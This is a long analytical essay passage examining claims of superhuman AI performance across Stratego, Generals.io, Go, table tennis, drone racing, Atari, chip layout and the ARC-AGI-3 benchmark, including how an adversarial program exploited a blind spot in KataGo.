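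The self-play training ran for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the belief network took another four days on four of them. That comes to about 3,100 chip-hours, or a few thousand dollars, for training the finished system, excluding salaries. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, which never matched the top human players, used about 500 times as much computing power. Much of the saving came from better learning, but a simulator that ran millions of game steps a second also helped a lot.

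The same techniques produced programs for three other games. One beat three leading players in four 50-game series of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Another set records in Hanabi, a co-operative card game, and a third beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu.

### Four GPUs and a laptop in Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game in which two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's general. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it, plus a scoreboard of total land and army size. Both move at the same time, every half-second.

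Straka and colleagues trained their agent for seven days on four GPUs (the graphics chips used for most AI training), without human examples or a league of training opponents. One network played both sides, and its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

That reward was useless at first because a program moving at random almost never finds the enemy general, so training began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart. Once the agent was winning at least 60% of its games against a random opponent, the distance increased, and after several such stages it reached the 17 or more steps of a real game. The agent trained only on the quarter of its moves that had turned out most surprisingly good or bad, which halved the time each round of training took.

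For real games, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's connection strengths over roughly the last thousand training rounds. In tests, the averaged network was consistently stronger than the latest version. They guess that averaging smooths out sudden changes and retains skills against kinds of opponents that the latest version no longer meets in self-play.

The finished agent ran on a laptop CPU without search. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 rated games and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa 189–67 and shimatetsu 32–18. The community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever, and shimatetsu shared the highest human rating of that period.

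The first score is overwhelming evidence that the agent was stronger under these conditions. The second is weaker evidence, because an equal player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. Even Mithraaaa won more than a quarter of the games, so the "superhuman" agent was far from unbeatable.

These were public games on the normal site, so the conditions were more natural than in a staged match, but half-second turns favour a computer. The agent could make only one move per turn, like everyone else, but it never needed longer to read the board or enter a move. There was no prize to encourage preparation. The game also has less human competition than Go or chess, with several thousand active players, few of whom can have spent decades on it.

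### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

By 2026, no-handicap Go matches between top programs and people had been uninteresting for years. That July, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game series in Seoul against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. KataGo is a free program that David Wu created and volunteers help to train. Shin won 2–1. Some headlines, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap.

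KataGo won the opening game on 17 July, when Shin resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). The American Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, said that Shin took KataGo's strange move on its second turn as a sign that it was setting out to exploit him. Shin then played too defensively and tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, where KataGo is most dangerous.

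Shin won the next game, on 19 July, by 4.5 points. He opened with a very long standard sequence in one corner. Because he had memorised it, he could fill a large part of the board with little risk, which left KataGo less room to catch up. The middle of the game was harder, and according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin thought at one point he was going to lose.

The decider on 21 July was calmer, with no wild fighting according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), and Shin won by 11.5 points. He received a car and 250 million won in prize money and fees.

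The clocks favoured Shin as well. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, so in a game of 300 moves it had at most 50 minutes of computing time. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. (An AI model wrote that item, so the hardware detail needs some caution.)

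### How large is KataGo's lead?

In an even game of Go, Black moves first and White receives about 7.5 points in compensation. With two stones, Black in effect moves twice before White moves, and in this series White received only half a point. Morse estimated that this handicap was worth 18 or 18.5 points to Shin at the start, while 羊城晚报 put it at about 17.

When one player always wins even games, a handicap can still measure the gap between the two. If Shin would win about half of a long series with a two-stone handicap, KataGo's lead over him at those settings is about two stones. Nobody involved seems to think he could do without the handicap. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes Shin as saying that beating AI on even terms is impossible at this point.

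Morse noticed that the last game's score suggests Shin could have kept an even game close, but called this absurd and didn't believe it. Shin started the game about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only seven points, slightly less than the compensation White receives in an even game.

A player who is 18 points ahead can give up a few points to avoid a complicated fight, and Shin did so. In an even game there is no lead to protect, so a player who avoided fights would probably lose slowly. KataGo could have taken more risks. Its developers created a handicap mode by training a network that searches deeply against one that searches less, so that the first learns which difficult moves a weaker opponent is likely to get wrong. Morse thought that the organisers had toned down some of these features. The two-stone figure therefore applies only to this version of KataGo, with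 these settings and 20 seconds a move.

Three games are also too few to tell whether two stones make the players equal. If the games were independent, Shin's two wins in three would give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for his chance of winning. But they weren't independent, because Shin changed his strategy after the first loss.

According to Morse, FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals on a Go server. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. Shin's result suggests he did better than professionals usually do against FineArt, and it makes a lead of, say, five stones hard to believe. But he also had five hours instead of a minute a move, serious prize money and an opponent that may have been playing below full strength, and the series isn't enough to separate these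 explanations.

### What a score measures

A match measures relative strength under particular rules. On the Elo scale, an 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 points, 189–67 to about 180, and 32–18 to 100. These leads aren't comparable between games. Sokota and colleagues warn that ratings are misleading even within Stratego, because its randomness can make two players look closer in strength than their results against a common opponent imply. A program with a good record against champions can also still lose to other opponents. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, cites programs trained specifically to exploit KataGo that won more than 97% of their games against it, even when KataGo used some search.

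The scores are very weak evidence of general ability. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the Go network can't play chess. Ataraxos is likewise a family of separately trained programs. The Generals.io agent can play only the two-player version of its game, and Straka and colleagues leave the team version for future work. Only the training method carried over from game to game, and each time it needed a new simulator or at least a new set of rules. Sokota and colleagues hope for practical uses only in problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

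A single match also cannot give a rate of growth. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win does not show how large the improvement was, since the expected score is close to 100% whether the lead is 1,000 Elo points or 3,000. Drawing a curve would require tests against suitable opponents at several dates or several levels of computing power.

The computing cost of a strong Stratego program fell roughly 500-fold in about three years, or nearly eightfold a year, while its play improved. But this comparison uses only two programs, built by different teams with different methods, and two points fit a straight line or a single jump as well as they fit an exponential curve.

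Shin credits years of study with KataGo for helping him reach the top of the rankings, so the program's progress has also made its opponent stronger. The sponsors plan to hold the series every year, which could eventually produce a trend that a single match can't show. But Morse expects them to strengthen KataGo's settings or change the handicap whenever Shin wins. A change in the score from one year to the next could then come from the player, the program or the match settings.

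## Contests in racing and table tennis

Go and Stratego programs compete under exactly the rules they practised with. Robots usually practise in a simulator that only approximates the real world, because practice on a real machine is slow, and crashes break it. Races and table tennis therefore test whether skills learned in simulation work in the real world, which board games do not. They also raise the question of how much of a win comes from learning and how much from better equipment.

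### From the simulator to a real machine

Engineers first measure how the machine and the objects around it move, and write equations that reproduce those movements. They then train the policy in this simulation, often for far more hours than a real machine would last. Finally, they copy the trained network onto the real machine, usually without further training.

An example from table tennis shows why small errors matter. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, describe Ace, a robot that the research company Sony AI built. With the values in their simulator, air resistance slows a ball moving at speed $v$ (in metres per second) by

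$$\frac{c_d\,\rho\,\pi r^2 v^2}{2m} \approx 0.154\,v^2$$

where $c_d$ is the drag coefficient, $\rho$ the density of air, $r$ the ball's radius and $m$ its mass. At 20 metres a second this comes to about 62 metres per second squared, more than six times the pull of gravity. A ball that starts at that speed covers about 2.73 metres in 0.17 seconds, almost the length of a table. If the real drag is 10% weaker, it covers about 5 centimetres more, so a shot that lands just inside the far edge in the simulator would miss the real table. The policy has no chance to correct this, because the ball has already left the racket.

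Sony AI's simulator had an error of this kind. According to the company's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), it overestimated drag on very fast shots, so smashes that landed in simulation flew long in reality. The team noticed only when stronger opponents led to harder hitting, which pushed the ball beyond the speeds they had measured well. RL can make such errors worse because it rewards whatever works in the simulator, including shots that would miss in reality.

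One remedy is to add noise to the simulator. Dürr and colleagues added random errors, delays and gaps to the simulated camera readings, and small random changes to the ball's motion after each bounce. When they later tested policies on recorded shots from real matches, those trained with realistic noise returned more balls than those trained with no noise or with two or four times the realistic amount.

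They also gave the ball's true position and spin to a second network, the critic, which makes the value estimates used in training. The policy received only the noisy readings it would get in a real match. The critic isn't used in matches, so the robot doesn't need perfect information after training.

### Racing in a game and in the air

Gran Turismo Sophy avoided the transfer problem because it raced in the same PlayStation game it had trained in. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) reports that it was faster than 95% of a large set of human players within a day or two of training. It trained for at least nine more days, and more than 45,000 driving hours in total, before it stopped improving. In July 2021 it beat three top drivers in solo time trials, but a team of four Sophys lost to four leading Japanese drivers by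 86 points to 70. The Sophys won the rematch that October by 104 to 52, after the developers enlarged the network and changed its training.

Wurman and colleagues trained Sophy against both its older versions and the game's slower built-in drivers, because ordinary self-play wasn't enough for this game. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and a program that had raced only against copies of itself would run into the back of that car and receive a penalty.

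Sophy chose its actions ten times a second, a rate that sounds roughly human. A referee pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that this rate is different from the delay before each decision, and asked how Sophy would do with a delay of 250 milliseconds. The developers replied that they had studied the effects of delay but had not raced Sophy with an artificial one. They argued that people's smoother control, at 60 actions a second, made up for any advantage Sophy gained. This reply is weak because their own tests had found no substantial benefit from acting more than ten times a second.

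Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, brought reinforcement learning to physical racing in 2023. Using its own camera, it won 15 of 25 one-on-one races against three human champions. It led throughout every race it finished, so it rarely had to deal with another drone in its way.

The same laboratory has since trained drones for races with several competitors. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for about 27 hours on a single consumer graphics card. At first the other drones were invisible and the policy could fly through them. Later it had to avoid them and cope with simulated air currents from their propellers. In three-quarters of cases its opponents were earlier versions of itself. The rest came from a fixed group of 20 policies, including four that flew as fast as possible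 and ignored the other drones.

Drone policies trained only for speed race poorly in a crowd. When four copies of one such policy raced in simulation, they had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. Across races of different sizes, the speed-only policies crashed 78% of the time, while a new policy trained with four drones on the track crashed 23% of the time. In a separate set of four-drone races, the new policy was only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the speed-only policy. With eight drones on the track, the average drone flying the new policy completed only 56% of the race.

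The human opponent in the real races was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, who flew the same model of drone. Each race lasted three laps.

| Contest | Learned policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Best time flying alone | 16.07 seconds | 17.11 seconds |
| Average share of race completed, one against one (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Average share of race completed, three drones against Schaepper (4 races) | 92% | 58% |

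Schaepper finished all ten of his solo flights, so inability to fly the course does not explain his crashes in the races. Geles and colleagues think he took more risks because he was behind. That is plausible, but nine races with one pilot are weak evidence about people in general. It is also unclear how safely the policy would fly when chasing a faster human. The solo times are clearer evidence that the policy was faster than Schaepper, although "superhuman" is a strong claim to base on beating one national champion.

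The competitors flew equally matched drones but received different information. A motion-capture system gave the policy every drone's position and velocity, while Schaepper had the usual video feed from his own drone. Geles and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest moving to onboard vision, which Swift already had.

### How Ace sees the ball and moves the racket

A table tennis ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin about 160 times a second, and shots are often less than half a second apart. Spin bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce, so a robot that tracks only the ball's position will often misjudge its path.

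Nine ordinary cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres. Three more devices measure spin by tracking the logo printed on the ball. Each uses moving mirrors and a telephoto lens to keep an event camera trained on the ball. The event camera greatly reduces blur because each pixel registers changes in brightness as they occur, instead of the camera taking complete pictures. A neural network quickly estimates the spin, and a slower method replaces that estimate with a better one when there is time. The average error in spin is about four turns a second.

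Every 32 milliseconds the policy receives the latest 15 readings of position and spin, along with the state of the arm. It outputs a target position and speed for each of the arm's eight joints. Conventional software works out a smooth path to those targets and checks that the arm could then come to rest without hitting the table or itself. If it couldn't, the arm follows an earlier path known to be safe.

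Dürr and colleagues trained the policy on single shots, each lasting from the moment an opponent hits the ball to Ace's reply. The policy earned rewards for returning the ball and, depending on the skill, for speed, spin or placement. They did not train Ace to win points, because that would have required a simulation of how people respond, which they did not have. In 2025 Ace used several policies with different skills, and a separate program chose among them.

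The developers created its serves without RL. They copied the toss from human demonstrations, used an evolutionary search to find ways of striking the ball, and kept the serves that expert players found difficult.

The arm has two sliding joints, which move it around the court, and six rotating ones. Its 3D-printed alloy parts are light and stiff. Measurements in the paper's *Supplementary Information* show that it was no stronger than a human player. In the 2025 matches, its fastest return left the racket at 16.4 metres a second, compared with 25.9 for the fastest human return, and the arm also produced less spin.

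### Ace's results, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 Ace played two professionals from Japan's national league and five elite players. The elite players had trained for at least ten years and practised about 20 hours a week. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, taking one of the seven games. Licensed umpires applied the official rules, except that the first player to reach 11 points won the game, even at 11–10.

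People tended to win points with shots faster than their average, while Ace's winning shots were about as fast as its other returns. This suggests that Ace won mainly by getting the ball back. One elite player who beat Ace found that it was weak against balls without spin, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*.

That December, Ace beat two new elite players and one of two new professionals, as Sony AI (2026) announced alongside the paper. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 best-of-three matches that Ace played against eight more professionals between February and April 2026.

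| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 2–0 |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 3–0 |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 5–1 |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 3–0 |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1–2 |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 2–0 |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1–1 |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0–3 |

Ace beat seven of the eight players at least once. Sony AI describes them as ranked professionals, though three of the seven were no longer ranked by then. Fourteen of the matches were internal assessments without outside umpires. Ace won seven and lost three of the ten matches that had outside umpires.

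Ace won 17 of its 24 matches, but it did much better against women, winning 13 of 14, than against men, winning 4 of 10. Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with more power or better serves could break through its defence. Her estimate for men seems too high, since three men who had never ranked above 99th beat Ace. On this evidence, Ace plays at a professional level but is not superhuman.

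Sony AI's table tennis robot clearly improved in a year, for several reasons. Sony AI made the policy network about twice as large and the critic about eight times as large, and added shots from stronger players to the training data. It also corrected the simulator's physics, fitted more powerful motors, removed over 4 kilograms from the robot and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Nobody has published how much each change contributed, so the improvement can't be used to measure progress in RL.

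### Learning or equipment?

Ace's largest advantage is its reaction time. The 2025 system took 10.2 milliseconds to locate the ball, about 5 to choose an action and another 5 to start moving, or 20.2 in total. Elite human players take 232 milliseconds. A ball moving at 10 metres a second travels 20 centimetres during Ace's delay and 2.3 metres during a person's.

Ace's fast reactions are especially useful when a ball clips the net. In one rally, its arm began to change course 49 milliseconds after the ball touched the net, and it made the return. A person would have needed almost another fifth of a second to react. The gap matters less in ordinary rallies, because good players start to predict a shot from the opponent's swing, before the ball leaves the racket. Ace's rally policy received no information about the opponent's body or racket.

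John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, considers the contest between Ace and human players unequal. *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes an email in which he praised the achievement but said that Sony had "gone at the task mob-handed". A person with two eyes has little chance of matching cameras all around the court, much as StarCraft players could not match AlphaStar's view of the map.

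Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told O'Brien that it would be easy to build a superhuman table tennis machine that fired the ball too fast for anyone to return. Sony AI had instead tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. The measurements support Spranger about the arm, but they don't address Billingsley's point about the cameras.

A better reply is that fast sensing is part of the machine. Players with unusually quick reactions don't have to give up that advantage, and a factory that installed such a robot would put cameras wherever they helped. This reply seems right if the claim is that Ace, as a complete system, can beat certain professionals under the rules of table tennis. The objection still applies to the claim that RL produced better judgement or skill than a human's, because the same cameras would help a robot with any kind of controller.

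Dürr and colleagues tested how much the sensors matter by replaying 139 serves and 484 other shots from the 2025 matches to a simulated Ace. Policies returned steadily fewer balls as the cameras became slower. Policies trained without spin measurements did significantly worse but still returned over 65% of the shots, probably because they could infer some of the spin from the ball's path. The tests did not include a delay as long as a human's.

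A fairer test would start by delaying Ace's readings by about 210 milliseconds and retraining it, since a policy trained with the wrong delay performs badly. Ace would also need to see the opponent's swing, which gives people cues that help them cope with the same delay. Two cameras at head height on Ace's side of the table would replace the ring of cameras around the court, and Ace would have to judge spin from their images alone. The arm needs less adjustment, although its shots should stay within the human range of speed and spin. The engineers could use the recorded shots for a cheap first trial before booking a professional.

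Even that would compare a whole robot with a whole person. To find out what RL contributes, Sony AI would need to keep Ace's arm and cameras and replace the learned policy with the best controller that engineers can write by hand. This would also test Dürr's claim to O'Brien that there is no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis.

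## Checks on the word superhuman: baselines, practice and exploitable weaknesses

The matches and races so far mostly measured typical strength, or how well a system does against ordinary strong opponents or on ordinary tasks. "Superhuman" could also refer to worst-case strength, which is how well the system does against the opponent or position that suits it least, or to how quickly it learns (sample efficiency). A system can be excellent in the typical case and poor in both other respects. Even in the typical case, whether a system counts as superhuman depends on which person supplies the human score.

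### Which human counts as 100%?

Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalised scores:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A program that plays no better than random button-pressing scores 0%, and one that matches the human scores 100%. For the Deep Q-Network (DQN, 2015), DeepMind's first widely known Atari program, the human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times, for at most five minutes each time.

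DQN's 2,539% at Video Pinball came from three numbers. Random play scored 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and the program 42,684, so the normalised score was

$$\frac{42{,}684 - 16{,}257}{17{,}298 - 16{,}257} = \frac{26{,}427}{1{,}041} \approx 25.39$$

The program scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester. The percentage is ten times that ratio because it is measured from the score of random play, which the tester barely beat. If the tester had scored 1,000 more points, the percentage would have been about 1,295%. The world record for Video Pinball is around 89 million points, and using that as the human score would reduce the program's result to 0.03%.

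Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with human world records as the baseline for 58 games. They looked at Rainbow, a much-improved successor to DQN. With the tester's scores set to 100%, Rainbow's median score was about 200%, far below the median world record of 4,400%. With the world records set to 100%, Rainbow's median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

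They also adopted stricter test conditions that other researchers had recommended. Atari games are deterministic, so a program can do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, the test software randomly repeated the program's actions a quarter of the time. The program no longer got a signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose among all 18 joystick actions, not just those that did something in the game. Rainbow's median fell to 2.6%, and the program beat one record.

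Scores also depend on the time limit. In some easy games a good program never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives it roughly six times the score of a 5-minute limit. People set their records over several hours. For their benchmark, Toromanoff and colleagues in effect dropped the limit and ended a game early only if the program went five minutes without scoring.

The record baseline is harsh because it compares a program's average over 100 games with the best single game any enthusiast has played. The tester is a reasonable stand-in for a competent newcomer. So in 2019 the evidence supported the claim that programs played most Atari games better than a competent newcomer, but almost none better than the best human. Later programs improved on this, and in 2023 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported beating 24 world records, using about 190 days' worth of play per game.

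### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a paper in *Nature* on an RL program that lays out computer chips. The program places a chip's large memory blocks one at a time, and conventional software then fits in the millions of much smaller components. The reward comes at the end and combines estimated wiring length with measures of crowding. The paper reported that the program took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all the key measures.

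Critics objected less to the comparison with people than to the lack of a comparison with strong competing software. Simulated annealing, an old method for the job, makes small random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but early on it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. A group inside Google that included Satrajit Chatterjee found that a well-tuned version produced better layouts than the RL program while using less computing power.

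In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, published its own tests of Google's chip-placement program. The group rebuilt the parts Google hadn't released and tried the program on chip designs available to other researchers. Simulated annealing usually beat it, and so did a commercial tool from Cadence. Kahng's group also found that Google's code started from a rough placement made by commercial software, and that its results got worse without that starting placement.

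Goldie, Mirhoseini and a colleague replied in 2024 that the San Diego group hadn't run their method as published. They said the group had skipped pretraining, which means training the program on other chips first, used about a twentieth of the computing power for gathering experience, stopped training too soon, and tested on chips made with older technology. Google didn't release a pretrained network until 2024, so the group couldn't have used one. According to Google, its engineers have used the program in three generations of its AI chips, and in the newest it placed 25 blocks with about 6% less wiring than human experts did.

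The point about pretraining is serious, because a method that is supposed to learn from earlier chips should be allowed to do so before a test. But Google's best evidence comes from private designs, on which nobody outside the company can try simulated annealing. Google manufactures the chips, which shows that the layouts are good but not that they are better than the best alternative. Although the program may well beat human experts, a much simpler method might beat them too, so it is still unsettled whether RL deserves the credit.

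### How much practice the programs needed

The table compares practice in hours or years of continuous play. Many copies of a program usually play at once, so the calendar time is much shorter. OpenAI Five, for example, accumulated 45,000 years of play in ten months.

| Learner | Practice | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hired tester, per Atari game | 2 hours | 100% by definition |
| DQN, per Atari game | 200 million frames, or 39 days | Below the tester on the median game |
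| Rainbow, per Atari game | 18 million frames, or 83 hours | Level with the tester on the median game |
| AlphaStar (January 2019 version) | Up to 200 years per agent | Beat two StarCraft professionals |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years | Beat the Dota 2 world champions |

The DQN and Rainbow figures come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), which points out that most people pick up an Atari game within a few minutes. If a professional player has practised for 10,000 hours, equivalent to about 1.1 years of continuous play, then OpenAI Five needed roughly 40,000 times as much practice as one of its opponents. AlphaStar needed about 175 times as much, and it also had a head start from imitating recorded human games.

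Irpan also argued that when a program has access to a game's rules, other methods can outperform reinforcement learning without any training. A standard tree search that used the Atari emulator to look ahead easily outscored DQN. Irpan called the comparison unfair because DQN did no searching, but that doesn't matter if the goal is only a high score.

Sample efficiency has improved a great deal since then. EfficientZero, a program that Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, reached a median of 109% after two hours of play per game, the same amount of time the tester had and one five-hundredth of DQN's total. It gets more out of each frame by learning to predict the results of its actions and planning with those predictions. However, the result covers 26 selected games rather than the usual 57, and the 100% mark is still the hired tester's performance.

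Even so, a program like EfficientZero learns each new game from scratch. People seem to be good at carrying over what they already know, and a more recent benchmark tests this ability directly.

### Learning an unfamiliar game while playing it

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark of the same name, a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and draw only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things act on purpose. Most of the games are private, so a model can't have practised on them.

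The score depends on how many actions a player needs when playing a game for the first time. If a typical successful human completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI gets $(h/a)^2$ for that level. With $h = 10$, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for each level is capped just above the human score. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

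At the launch in March 2026 no leading model scored above 0.5%. By November one scored 100%.

| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Company's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

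The latest standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize lists the 100% on its results page.

A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes alone let GPT-5.6 Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

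Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the widely repeated jump from 7.8% to 99.9% mixes two test setups. On the same setup, the jump was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous for two months. Constantin also noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, well above its best result on the standard harness.

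The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapter, the best models learn these games at least as efficiently as typical successful newcomers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra turned what it saw into compact logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of a game and plan ahead.

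"Typical successful newcomer" is a peculiar baseline because, as the forum commenter momom2 objected, it counts only people who succeeded. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* supports momom2's objection. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

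An average person would score well below 100%, so the gap between people and AI in March 2026 looked larger than it was, and the later AI scores are more impressive. But nobody has compared the models with the best human puzzle solvers. The scoring also gives almost no credit for beating the baseline by a wide margin, so the benchmark can't track further progress by models at the top of the scale.

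The models are efficient in actions but cost more than the human testers. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The testers were paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $21 a game at most. Cheaper systems are catching up, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card.

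Frieder's system learns by trying short batches of actions and writing the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code to files that it can consult later. Its connection strengths don't change in response to the test games, so this is quite unlike the trial-and-error training that produced DQN. A program closer to DQN's approach won the benchmark's preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, by learning which actions changed the screen and trying many of them.

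### What people bring to a new game

Defenders of RL reasonably respond to the practice totals by pointing out that a person new to a game doesn't start from nothing. Evolution has shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the player has spent a lifetime learning about ladders, keys and falling objects. DQN started with raw pixels and had to learn even that the screen contained objects.

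In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a new video game. They redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise the objects or guess what they did. The time people needed rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20, so prior knowledge had made them at least ten times as fast. An RL program needed about 4 million button presses, or 37 hours of play, for the original game. People playing the redrawn version were still around a hundred times as fast as that. They also still had some prior knowledge, since they expected the game to have a goal and knew how to look for it.

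Counting a person's previous experience as practice does not close the gap with the largest training totals. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 13 years. If all of that counts, AlphaStar used 15 times as much practice and OpenAI Five more than 3,000 times as much. Rainbow, at 83 hours, used far less.

It is harder to say how much evolution should count as human practice. It involved vast numbers of lives, but only the genome could pass on the results, and it holds about 750 megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain. That is too little to store detailed skills, and none of our ancestors played Dota. Evolution more plausibly gave people a good learning method and some useful expectations. Pointing to evolution helps answer the charge that RL programs are hopelessly bad learners, but anyone who does so also concedes that people have a better method for learning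 new tasks, wherever it came from.

The same accounting has to apply to language models. Astra met each ARC-AGI-3 game for the first time, as the human testers did, but a large language model has been trained on trillions of words, while a person hears or reads perhaps a few hundred million by the age of 20. The model's training may also have included many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, a Google model used the benchmark's colour code although the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

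In at least this one setting, the best models now learn a new task with as little practice as people need, although their earlier training used far more data than any person has. Someone who wants to use a finished model on an unfamiliar problem should care more about how much practice it needs on that problem. The total amount of data matters for the growth claim, since developers have to pay for all of that earlier training before a model can learn quickly.

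### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Worst-case strength is a separate matter, and the clearest evidence about it comes from Go. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues set out to beat KataGo, the program that later played Shin Jin-seo. They trained an adversary, a program meant only to beat one fixed version of KataGo, not to be a stronger Go player in general.

In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses the program's own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained only on games against KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and then facing stronger ones as its results improved. Its training took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

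The first successful adversary won on a technicality. It got KataGo to end games early, when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary the win. Go players found this unimpressive, and the researchers then trained a second adversary that captured stones.

In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a small, safe group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses a huge number of stones at once. Competent human players would see the danger many moves earlier. Nobody has fully explained the mistake, but such rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them.

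This adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any professional. Yet it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a circle as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings can't represent such a circle, because they give each player a single number and predict that the player with the higher number wins.

People could copy the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the research team, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help during play. His wins refute the claim that no human could reliably beat the version he faced. They show KataGo's worst-case performance, whereas Shin's handicap series, played against a later version, tested its typical strength.

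The weakness wasn't unique to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player of its ordinary strength should never win.

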